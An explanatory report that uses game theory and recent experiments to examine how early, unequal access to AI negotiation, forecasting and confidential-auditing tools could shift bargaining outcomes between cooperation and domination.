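# Who gets AI bargaining, forecasting and verification tools first, and whether the result is cooperation or domination

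## What are AI coordination tools, and why might it matter who has them first?

AI coordination tools help people, companies or governments find an agreement, settle its terms and check that everyone keeps it. They are appealing because parties often miss deals that would benefit all of them. Negotiators run out of time to explore the options, hide what they would accept because revealing it would weaken their position, and reject promises they can't check. Software that eased these difficulties could prevent lawsuits, strikes and possibly wars.

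AI coordination tools could also make one party much harder to bargain with. If only one side can forecast the other's moves, that side may get more out of a deal. In this report, the leader is the party that gets the tools first, and a follower is a party that gets them later or never. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that groups with better negotiation or forecasting tools could gain an illegitimate advantage over everyone else, in the extreme case enough for a power grab, and that the most powerful actors get better technology by default. The profile still favours building the tools, partly because it holds that truly malicious actors are rare and most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding. That is a fair reply to the worry about malice, but it does less to address a government that means no harm and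 asks for better terms once it can get them, as governments ordinarily do.

### Three designs

Many of the concrete proposals come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle advanced AI. Its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that developers might build from near-term AI. The designs for negotiation, forecasting and monitoring are the most relevant here.

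For negotiation, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI delegates with a mediator between them. Each party briefs its own delegate, which reads the background documents and asks questions until it has a working model of what the party wants and would trade away. The delegates then negotiate through the mediator, a neutral system run by a trusted third party. Both sides can tell it things they would not tell each other, such as the lowest price they would take. The mediator searches for deals that both would welcome and proposes them without revealing these secrets. Each delegate then brings the proposal to its party and explains why getting more would be hard.

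Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting tool in its instalment on strategic awareness. A user types a loose question about the future, such as whether a neighbouring country would back down over a tariff. The system turns it into several precise questions with checkable answers, looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for current information, possibly including the user's private data, and returns probabilities. The aim is to match the accuracy of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. A companion design runs hundreds of simulated futures, with AI systems playing the main actors, and reports where small changes could lead to a very different result. A negotiator could use it to test an ultimatum before delivering it.

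In confidential monitoring, organisation A has made organisation B a promise that only A's secret records can confirm. The two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of A's data, requests whatever seems to be missing, and sends both sides a report. The report covers the auditor's conclusions, the quality of its access, and any attempts it met to distort the findings. The auditor's operator then deletes its copy of A's data. In a more ambitious version, the hardware itself would give grounds for confidence that the right program was running and could not leak or keep anything, so B would not have to trust any operator. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability.

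A cartel could use every one of these designs. Firms that fix prices have long suspected one another of secretly undercutting, but none wants to show the others its accounts. A confidential auditor would solve this problem. People planning a coup similarly need to know who is really with them. Forethought lists price-setting, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses, along with AI companies colluding against the rest of society. Its researchers still expect that speeding up some versions would do good on balance. They argue that someone will almost certainly build the technology anyway, and that early work can influence which versions arrive and how widely they spread. They call the balance of harms and benefits an open question. Their list of ways power could shift begins with the possibility that some actors may get earlier or better access than others.

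### What exists in late 2026

Of these tools, forecasting is the furthest along. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI systems and professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a follower with an ordinary bot would forecast noticeably worse than a leader with one of the best.

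On a different test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that sports databases or climate records could settle some of the questions. The first objection does not apply to the near tie on Metaculus, which uses fresh human forecasts. The second still partly applies for a negotiator, who often wants to know what a particular adversary will do in a situation with few precedents.

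Negotiators already use AI as a private adviser. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a Moscow conference that he uses AI to analyse draft peace deals with Ukraine. He gave the example of asking how to make the agreement reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian news report *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026). The quality of AI advice is middling. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT, 2026) graded six leading models on conflict-resolution advice, and the best scored 47 out of 100, although five of the six had improved since the year before.

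Neutral systems are further behind. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026) describes an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, the AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the award. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation*, which draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, suggests that AI could support mediators in peace talks by translating, summarising information, exploring scenarios and monitoring agreements. It also warns that AI could damage neutrality, confidentiality and the mediator's control.

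High-stakes neutral mediation by AI does not yet exist. Forethought writes that the security it would need "isn't possible today", and that full neutral arbitration by AI would require a degree of fairness that nobody can yet achieve. Tools that serve one side are therefore arriving before tools that rivals can share. A government can already get an AI forecaster and drafting assistant for itself, but it and its rival have no AI mediator or auditor that both could safely trust with their secrets.

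### A basic model of bargaining

People who study such disputes usually start with a model from political science. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, when fighting hurts both sides and they could avoid the losses by agreeing beforehand how to divide what they are fighting over. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits and trade wars.

Take two parties who dispute a stake worth 100. If they fight, the leader wins all of it with probability 0.6 and pays a cost of 10 whatever happens. The follower wins with probability 0.4 and pays 15. On average, a fight is worth this much to each:

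- Leader: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- Follower: 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

These are their reservation values, the least each will accept, because each can get that much without a deal. They add up to 75, while a peaceful division shares out the full 100. The remaining 25 is the surplus, which equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting because a deal avoids them. Any division that gives the leader between 50 and 75 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

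Fearon showed that a range of this kind always exists if the parties can divide the stake finely enough and do not like gambling with it. His first explanation for why they sometimes still fail to agree is private information together with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the follower has secret grounds for thinking that it would win with probability 0.7. It will then hold out for 55 while the leader still wants 50, and together these exceed the stake of 100. Talking may not help, because a weak party would make the same claim, but a forecast or a mediator that both sides trusted might. Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Monitoring helps to the extent that fear of getting caught keeps the parties to the deal.

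A coordination tool can change the numbers in several ways. Except in the last row, the table assumes that the parties split the surplus evenly, which is a simplification rather than a prediction.

| Situation | Leader's reservation value | Follower's reservation value | Surplus | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 50 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| A tool finds 20 of extra value in a deal | 50 | 25 | 45 | 72.5 | 47.5 |
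| A tool raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.75 | 65 | 10 | 25 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| A tool tells the leader the follower's reservation value | 50 | 25 | 25 | 74 | 26 |

The extra value in the second row might come from a trade that neither side had thought of, or from monitoring that lets both stop paying for guards. The surplus grows, and both parties gain. In the third row, better forecasts help the leader plan a fight. The amount to share is the same as before, but the follower loses 15 even with an even split of the surplus, because it would now get much less without a deal. In the last row, the stake and the fight are unchanged, but the leader has learned that the follower would settle for 25, so it offers 26 and refuses to go higher. The follower loses its information rent, the extra share that a party gets because the other side does not know its reservation value.

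One tool can do several of these things at once, and then the total value is a poor guide to who gains. Suppose the leader's tool finds 20 of extra value and also raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.75. The reservation values are 65 and 10, the surplus is 45, and an even split gives the leader 87.5 and the follower 32.5. The two sides now have 120 to share instead of 100, but the follower is 5 worse off than before. The tool would have to create 30 of new value, twice what the shift in the odds takes from the follower, for the follower to break even.

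### Orders of access and how to judge the outcome

The order of access to the tools can be exclusive (one party alone has them), staged (groups get them in turn) or simultaneous (everyone gets them together). Deliberate sharing is separate from this order, and means that the leader chooses to give the tools, or only the use of them, to others who could not yet have built them. For instance, a leader might answer a follower's forecasting questions but keep the model to itself. Simultaneous access may still be unequal. Forethought points out that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, those who can afford the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre the rest.

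A cooperative outcome is an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as before the tools existed. In a hegemonic outcome, one party sets the terms, and the others accept only because refusing would now leave them worse off than they were before the tools.

For example, suppose the division in the first row of the table, 62.5 to the leader and 37.5 to the follower, is already in force when the tools arrive. Until then, the follower could safely refuse any demand for more, because fighting would have got the leader only 50. Now a tool raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.75. Fighting is then worth 65 to the leader, more than the 62.5 it already has, so its threat to fight is credible. A follower that refuses can expect only 10, so when the leader demands 77.5, the follower accepts the remaining 22.5.

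The follower is 12.5 better off than it would be with no deal, but 15 worse off than it was under the old status quo. The comparison with no deal is useless as a test because a party that understands its position never accepts less than its reservation value. Every bargain made under threat would pass, including a robbery victim handing over a wallet. The more the leader's tool worsens the follower's no-deal outcome, the more generous any given offer looks by that comparison, whereas the old status quo stays fixed.

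The test measures only whether the tools left a follower worse off, not whether its earlier position was fair. The follower may have held more than it deserved, or been about to lose it anyway.

The tool in the last row of the table would not have overturned the standing division of 37.5, because the follower could have refused and the leader would still have had no reason to fight. In this model, knowing the other side's reservation value helps when a matter is still open, but reopening a settled one requires a change in what happens if talks fail.

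Cooperative outcomes can be very lopsided. If the leader finds 20 units of new value and keeps all of it, the outcome still counts as cooperative because the follower is no worse off. Some results fit neither definition, such as an actual fight or a bad deal that the leader tricks the follower into signing. Both definitions also cover only effects on the parties to the bargain, so a price-fixing pact can be cooperative among its members even though their customers pay higher prices.

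## Does knowing more than the other side help a bargainer?

Free information can never hurt someone who decides alone. Suppose a farmer can harvest today and earn 60, or wait until tomorrow and earn 100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. With even odds of rain, waiting earns only 50 on average, so the farmer harvests today. A perfect forecast raises average earnings from 60 to 80, because the farmer then waits when tomorrow will be dry and harvests today when it will rain. A forecast that is right 70% of the time raises them to 65. One that is right 55% of the time adds nothing, because waiting when it predicts dry weather would earn only 55 on average, so the farmer ignores it.

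The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. It assumes that the farmer knows how reliable the forecast is, and that having it does not change the weather. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, explain why the result no longer holds with several players: the others may change their behaviour when one player learns more. A bargainer can lose more from that reaction than it gains from the information.

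### One offer to a follower of unknown strength

In the first case, the other side can't do much about a bargainer knowing more. The basic model assumed that the leader knew how much a fight would hurt the follower. Fearon dropped that assumption to show how war can start even when both sides agree on who would probably win. In his model, one side makes a single demand, and the other either gives in or fights.

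Keep the stake of 100, the leader's 0.6 chance of winning and its cost of 10, so that a fight is still worth 50 to the leader. The follower's cost is now its own secret: 5 if it is tough and 25 if it is weak, with even odds. A tough follower can expect 40 − 5 = 35 from a fight and a weak one 40 − 25 = 15. Each accepts any offer that at least matches this. The leader makes one final offer, and only two are worth considering:

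- **Offer 35.** Both kinds of follower accept, and the leader keeps 65.
- **Offer 15.** A weak follower accepts and the leader keeps 85, but a tough one fights and the leader gets 50 on average. Overall it can expect 67.5.

The leader therefore offers 15, and half the time there is a fight. If it has a tool that identifies which type of follower it faces, it offers 35 to a tough follower and 15 to a weak one. It then never fights and gets 75 on average. Neither type of follower is worse off, because a weak one still gets 15 and a tough one gets 35 from the deal, the same as it would have averaged by fighting. The leader's gain of 7.5 comes entirely from avoiding fights, which wasted 15 each and happened half the time.

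Suppose instead that a fight would cost the weak follower 15, so that it would settle for 25. An uninformed leader would average 62.5 by offering everyone 25 and gets 65 by offering 35, so it offers 35 and nobody fights. With the tool, the leader offers a weak follower only 25, which raises its expected payoff to 70. The weak follower loses its information rent of 10, and there is no peace dividend because nobody would have fought without the tool.

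So the same tool can either prevent war or only take from the follower, depending on whether the leader was gambling before it had the tool. With these numbers, the leader gambles once the weak follower's cost is above 20. It would also gamble at a cost of 15 if it were 70% sure that the follower was weak, or if its own cost of fighting fell below 5. Fearon proved something similar for a continuous range of possible costs, showing that some risk of war always remains if the cost of fighting is low enough for the side making the demand. Powell (2006) describes the choice as a trade-off between risk and return, in which a bigger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it.

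Real tools make mistakes, and their errors matter more than one might expect. The table also includes a tool that correctly identifies either kind of follower 80% of the time.

| Weak follower's cost | Leader's tool | Leader expects | Follower expects | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 67.5 | 25 | 50% |
| 25 | Right 80% of the time | 71.5 | 27 | 10% |
| 25 | Perfect | 75 | 25 | 0% |
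| 15 | None | 65 | 35 | 0% |
| 15 | Right 80% of the time | 67.5 | 31 | 10% |
| 15 | Perfect | 70 | 30 | 0% |

When the weak follower's cost is 25, the imperfect tool is good for both sides. The follower does better than against a perfect tool, because the leader sometimes mistakes a weak follower for a tough one and offers more than it needs to. When the cost is 15, the imperfect tool causes fights that a leader without the tool would never have risked. The leader trusts a reading of "weak" and offers 25, but one time in five the follower is tough. At this cost, any accuracy between 60% and 100% has this effect. A leader trying to forecast a particular adversary's breaking point could easily have a tool in this range without knowing it.

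These results depend on several assumptions. The offer is final, the leader knows the possible costs and their odds, and the follower's secret concerns only its own costs, not the leader's chance of winning. The two sides never meet again, because if they did, a weak follower might fight now to look tough in later disputes.

### Why the follower can't just say so

A tough follower can't prevent a fight by announcing that it is tough, because a weak one would say the same to get 35 instead of 15. Fearon showed that if announcements involve no expense or risk, and the leader doesn't choose its demand at random, the leader makes the same demand whatever the follower announces, and the risk of war does not change. Expensive or risky signals, such as mobilising troops, can be more convincing because a weaker state might not dare to send them, but they can also make war more likely.

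Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning made little impression because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to talk tough whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because the question would have made Germany look like the aggressor. A forecasting tool would have been useful here because it doesn't have to rely on what governments say they will do.

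But superior knowledge doesn't always improve the offers a party receives. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia knew none of this and refused to compromise because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to fight. In Fearon's account, a state in Japan's position has good reason to keep its plans and capabilities secret, because an enemy who learns them can prepare. Such knowledge may help a party win a war after bargaining has failed to prevent it.

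Fearon also raised a problem with this explanation. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders should sometimes conclude from an adversary's refusal to back down that it is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of an adversary's willingness to fight. Leaders may disagree about their chances of winning mainly because they reason badly about a complicated question. If so, a good forecasting tool could prevent some wars even without uncovering any secrets.

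### Who gets to make the offer

The leader does so well in these examples because the follower can't make a counteroffer. If the follower made the one final offer instead, the leader would gain nothing from knowing the follower's costs. The follower knows that a fight is worth 50 to the leader, so it would offer 50 and keep the other 50.

Or suppose that the two sides always find a deal and split the surplus evenly. With possible costs of 5 and 25, a fully informed leader now averages 62.5, less than the 67.5 it could expect if it had no information but could issue an ultimatum. With costs of 5 and 15, the figures are 60 and 65, so in both cases the ultimatum is worth more to the leader than the tool.

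Myatt and Rasmusen (2011) make the same point about monopolies in *Posted Prices vs. Haggling*. In the textbook account, customers can't haggle, so a monopolist that knows what each one would pay can charge exactly that and capture all the gains from the sale. If each sale instead splits the gains evenly, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist earns the same as it would by posting one price for everyone. With other demand curves, it can earn more or less.

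Privacy can be worth a lot to a follower even when both sides bargain freely. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, Van Damme and Lang (2024) consider two parties who know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them and that some agreement is better than a breakdown. Only the party itself knows how bad a breakdown would be for it. If the parties can pay each other money and every combination of their possible secrets could occur, any procedure that always ends in agreement must give a party the same expected payoff however bad a breakdown would be for it. Otherwise, the party would lie about how bad a breakdown would be whenever doing so earned it better terms.

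The offer of 35 to everyone, for example, gives the weak follower as much as the tough one. The offer of 15 does treat them differently, but it leads to a fight whenever the follower is tough. Even a neutral AI mediator that heard both sides' secrets in confidence could not solve this problem. If it used the fallbacks they reported to set the terms and still always reached a deal, the parties would have reason to lie to it. A leader's tool that estimates the follower's fallback from outside doesn't need the follower to disclose it. Once both sides know the fallbacks, standard theories of bargaining predict better terms for whoever has the better one, so the weak follower loses the protection that secrecy gave it.

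### How information can hurt the party that has it

So far the extra knowledge has never harmed the leader. It can do so if the other side knows about it and moves first.

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both choose their output at the same moment, each makes 40 units, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. Now one firm gets a tool that shows it the rival's output before it chooses its own, and the rival knows this. The rival raises its output to 60. The firm with the tool sees this and makes 30, its best reply. The price falls to 30, the rival earns 1,800, and the better-informed firm earns only 900.

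The firm with the tool would like to promise that it will ignore what it sees and make 40. If the rival believed this, it would return to 40 as well. But once the rival has made 60, making 40 would push the price down to 20 and earn the firm 800 instead of 900, so the promise isn't credible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game and call the firm that moves first the leader, although here the leader is the firm without the tool.

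The harm occurs only if the rival can't change its output later and knows that the other firm is watching. If the rival didn't know about the tool, it would make 40, the watcher would reply with 40, and the tool would change nothing. Bertschinger and colleagues gave the second firm a noisy view of the first firm's output and found that slightly reducing the noise could help or hurt either firm, depending on how noisy the view was to begin with.

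In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objected that examples like this compare two different games, one in which everyone knows that the firm can see and one in which everyone knows that it can't. Neyman instead put both situations inside a single larger game and changed what one player knows while leaving everyone else's information alone. The better-informed player then can't end up worse off. The damage in the Stackelberg game therefore comes from the rival's knowledge of the tool, which gives a leader a reason to hide its tools, or at least be vague about how good they are.

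People may also refuse to deal with someone who knows more than they do. The classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose that an object is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every sale would create value. But only the owner knows what the object is worth, and the owner will accept a price of 60 only if it is worth 60 or less to them. An object sold at that price is therefore worth 30 to the owner on average, and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. The buyer loses on average at any price, so a sensible buyer never buys. This assumes that the buyer can't inspect the object, that the owner can't offer a guarantee, and that the buyer can walk away at no cost.

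Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the idea in 1982. If traders start from an efficient division of their goods, share the same prior beliefs, and all know that everyone is willing to trade, new private information alone gives them no reason to trade, because each takes the other's willingness as a sign that the deal is a bad one. *Lemonade from Lemons*, a theoretical paper on markets with unequal information, finds that even when sales do happen, a seller who knows more than the buyer usually gets less than the seller's best possible payoff.

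A government with far better climate forecasts could run into this problem when it proposes a thirty-year treaty on sharing a river. Its neighbour may well wonder what the forecasts show and turn down a fair offer. But suspicion protects the neighbour only if it can manage without a deal. The weak follower in the earlier example knows exactly what an offer of 25 is worth, so it has no reason to suspect a trick, and it accepts because the alternative is a fight.

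Forecasts can also prevent agreements by arriving too early. Suppose two regions know that one of them will have a drought that costs it 100, and each is equally likely to be the one. If both dislike risk, they would agree to share the loss, so that each pays 50 for certain. But if a public forecast shows which region will have the drought before they sign, the other region has no reason to sign. Before the forecast comes out, each region therefore faces an even chance of losing 100, which is worse for both than a certain loss of 50. The economist Jack Hirshleifer first gave examples of this kind, and Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) review the work that followed. A private forecast would also prevent the agreement, because the region that has it would sign only if it expected the drought, and the other region would know this and refuse.

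Ignorance can protect against threats, as Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat works only if it reaches its target, so a blackmailer who knows that a letter won't arrive has no reason to write it. This protects the target only if the blackmailer knows the target is ignorant and has something to lose by carrying out the threat. Otherwise, the target may suffer for ignoring a demand it never received. A government with an AI system that reads every signal within seconds loses this protection, because it can't pretend to have missed an ultimatum.

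There are also cases in which it pays to learn something, but not everything. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, study a seller who names one price to a buyer. Put on a scale of 100, their example has a buyer whose value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100:

- A buyer who knows nothing about its value will pay up to the average of 50. The seller charges 50, and the buyer gains nothing on average.
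- A buyer who knows its exact value also faces a price of 50. It buys half the time and gains 12.5 on average.
- A buyer with the best possible rough estimate pays about 20 and gains about 30.

The rough estimate works by lowering the price. It spreads the buyer's estimates so that the seller would earn the same from any price between about 20 and 87, and the seller picks the lowest. The buyer then always buys, sometimes for more than the object turns out to be worth.

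This works only if the seller knows how well informed the buyer is, though the seller need not know what the buyer has learned. Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, drop that assumption and let the buyer purchase information in private. A buyer who expected a price of 20 would buy regardless of what the rough estimate showed, so it would pay nothing for the estimate, and the good outcome would no longer occur. As the cost of information shrinks towards zero, the price settles at about 71.5 and the buyer gains just over 4. A buyer who already had all the information would gain three times as much. Cheap access to an AI adviser may therefore be a poor substitute for already knowing the answer, at least when the seller sets the price and can't tell whether the buyer has consulted the adviser.

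None of these traps is universal. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes situations where everyone benefits from more information because a single outcome is best for all of them. Bargainers rarely share a best outcome, although they come closest when searching for new sources of joint value.

### Using a secret without losing it

A tool that is most useful while secret may be exposed each time its owner uses it, a problem wartime codebreakers also faced. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a player who can always guess a rival's next move correctly but may choose to guess wrong. The rival keeps an estimate of how often the player guesses right and leaves for good once it exceeds a threshold.

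Suppose the rival starts with an estimate of 1 in 4, as if it had seen one right guess and three wrong ones, and will leave if the estimate goes above 1 in 2. Two right guesses bring the estimate exactly to the threshold. The player can then take a third win and lose the rival, or miss on purpose and win every second round from then on. Missing on purpose is better if a win in the next round is worth at least 62% of a win now. If the rival's threshold were 1 in 10, the player could win only one round in ten over the long run, and holding back would be better only if a win in the next round were worth at least 93% of a win now. The player therefore has more reason to take an immediate win when the rival is more suspicious.

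Wang acknowledges that the rival in Wang's model is rather mechanical. It counts hits and misses but would never notice a suspiciously regular pattern in the misses. The target in *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith 2024) is cleverer. In each round it issues orders that ought to fit its circumstances, and a spy may or may not be reading them. It can issue misleading orders, but these serve it less well. A spy who is listening sometimes holds back and acts as if it knew nothing, so a long silence doesn't prove that nobody is listening. Each quiet round makes the target less suspicious and its orders more honest, which makes striking more tempting. Once suspicion is low enough, the orders are completely honest and a spy who is listening is certain to strike.

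After the strike, the target knows that the spy is listening. It then mixes true and false orders, and the spy's advantage nearly vanishes. The formulas of Bils and colleagues measure losses on a scale where the spy loses 1 if its guess is completely wrong. If the target loses 0.2 by sending a false order, an exposed spy loses 0.24 per round on average, compared with 0.25 if it didn't listen. The target loses 0.36, compared with 0.25 if nobody were listening. Open surveillance leaves the two sides worse off in total in this example, since the target's added loss is eleven times the spy's gain.

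A target may profit from espionage if it knows how good the spy is. Wang describes a model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano in which a monopolist can deter a potential competitor by expanding its capacity, and the competitor spies on the monopolist with an imperfect intelligence system. If both firms know how accurate the system is, the monopolist benefits from being watched, and benefits more as accuracy rises. If only the competitor knows, greater accuracy helps the competitor. In Solan and Yariv's *Games with Espionage*, players can buy noisy information about their opponents' plans. According to Wang's summary, the paper finds the same two effects: the spy gains from knowing an opponent's plan, but an opponent that expects to be spied on can use this to commit itself to a tough plan.

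Secrets are also harder to keep from several opponents. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) models an informed power facing two uninformed opponents at once, each of whom can see how it treats the other. If the power uses its knowledge against one, the other may learn some of what it knows. Under some conditions the informed power can still do as well as if the two contests were separate, but under others it can't. The model assumes that the contests go on indefinitely and that every gain for the informed power is a loss for an opponent.

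Information can also be something to trade. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Strategic Information Exchange*, give an example in which each of two players must repeatedly guess the result of a coin toss that only the other has seen. The coins are biased, so guessing the likelier side is right two-thirds of the time. The players can't talk, so they can share what they know only through their guesses, which sometimes means making a guess they think is probably wrong. If the game has a known last round, they exchange nothing, because neither wants to be the last to give information away. If it has no fixed end and the players are patient enough, they can exchange almost everything, a little at a time. A leader and a follower may find it hard to trade information this way if both expect the leader's advantage to end on a particular date.

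The most hopeful result about espionage comes from *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui 1989), which studies two players who meet repeatedly when there is some probability that one will discover the other's entire strategy in advance. Suppose that both plan to cheat each other forever. Either could add a clause to its plan saying that if the other side cooperates in the first round, it will cooperate from then on for as long as the other side does. If nobody reads the plan, the clause has no effect, because the other side cheats as expected. A spy who reads it will see that cooperating in the first round leads to a much better outcome than endless cheating, and will cooperate. Endless cheating is therefore no longer stable, because each player can do better by adding the clause.

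The argument applies only if the players have a long relationship and care about later rounds, and if the leak reveals a player's whole plan, including how it would respond to moves it doesn't expect. An AI delegate's written instructions might reveal that much, but a tool that estimates only the least a follower would accept does not. A single ultimatum also has no later rounds in which either side could reward the other for cooperating.

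## Do stronger AI negotiators win better terms?

When two AI agents haggle over a price, the stronger one usually gets the better deal. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw this happen when AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Each of 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office received $100 and a Claude agent to trade for them. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without asking their owners for approval.

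Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each volunteer was equally likely to get an agent using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers did not know about this comparison. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to hand over the goods.

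In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences, because the median price was $12. One person sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

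The volunteers hardly noticed any of this. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both parties, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to show it. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it is also about what we would see if a fifth of people could tell the difference and the rest chose at random. However, these volunteers saw all four sets of results side by side, while an ordinary user would see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

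This was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic calls it a pilot. The agents chose whom to deal with, so some of the price advantage may come from finding keener buyers rather than from haggling. An owner whose agent found no deal kept the bicycle. The weaker side got a smaller share of the gains from trade, so the outcome was unequal but still cooperative.

### Where the extra money comes from

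A stronger agent could do better by finding a more valuable deal or by taking a larger share of the same deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, could distinguish the two because they knew what the best possible contract was worth. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller bargain over the quantity of a product and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both know how much each loses by waiting.

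Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations and compared the results with those of matched pairs. The table gives the buyer's share of the profit.

| Buyer's agent | Against a GPT-5-mini seller | Against a GPT-5.2 seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the profit possible under the best contract, and matched pairs 96.1%, a difference that chance could explain. So the stronger model gained at the weaker model's expense. Starting from two GPT-5-mini agents, upgrading only the buyer added 10.4 points to the buyer's share, and upgrading only the seller added 6.7 points to the seller's. When the other side upgraded later, it recovered 14.4 points if it was the seller but only 2.7 if it was the buyer.

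GPT-5.2 got more as a seller by holding out. Its sales to GPT-5-mini took 2.46 rounds on average, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was selling to it, and it earned $931 per negotiation instead of $680. The efficiency figures don't include losses from delay, but in a strike or a siege, holding out for a bigger share also destroys some of what is being divided.

Patience mattered more than the choice of model. In these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when delay hurt the buyer more to about 67% when it hurt the seller more. The gap between the best and worst pairing of models for the buyer was about 17 percentage points. A follower with a weaker agent and plenty of time may therefore beat a leader in a hurry. But Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. A real follower would have to convince the leader that it could wait, which would be hard because an impatient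 follower would make the same claim.

An older study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that using a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Its agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and houses with real retail prices. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, bargained with itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Three weaker models got only 3.0% to 5.1% off when they bought from it, and gave 11.3% to 17.4% off when they sold to it. Weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less money than DeepSeek-R1 did, while weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. These payment figures depend heavily on the most expensive properties, because the average payment was about $1.4 million. They also cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal.

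Some of the weak agents' losses came from blunders. Buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and the seller then quoted that figure, even when it was above the list price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. Liang and Xu found the same pattern a year later. The two oldest models they tested made contracts that would lose money for one side in 36% and 20% of negotiations, although the instructions forbade it. The best models never made such contracts when they bargained with copies of themselves. A simple automatic check on each contract would prevent most of these errors, so a follower could avoid the worst losses without the best model.

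### A better model is not always a better bargainer

Capability was a less reliable guide to which agent won better terms when the agents came from different companies. Liang and Xu also matched the best models they had from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba against one another. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was good at working out an efficient contract. When it negotiated with itself, it found 98.7% of the available profit, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did. But it was bad at getting a decent price, and kept only 27.3% of the profit as a seller against the other companies' models.

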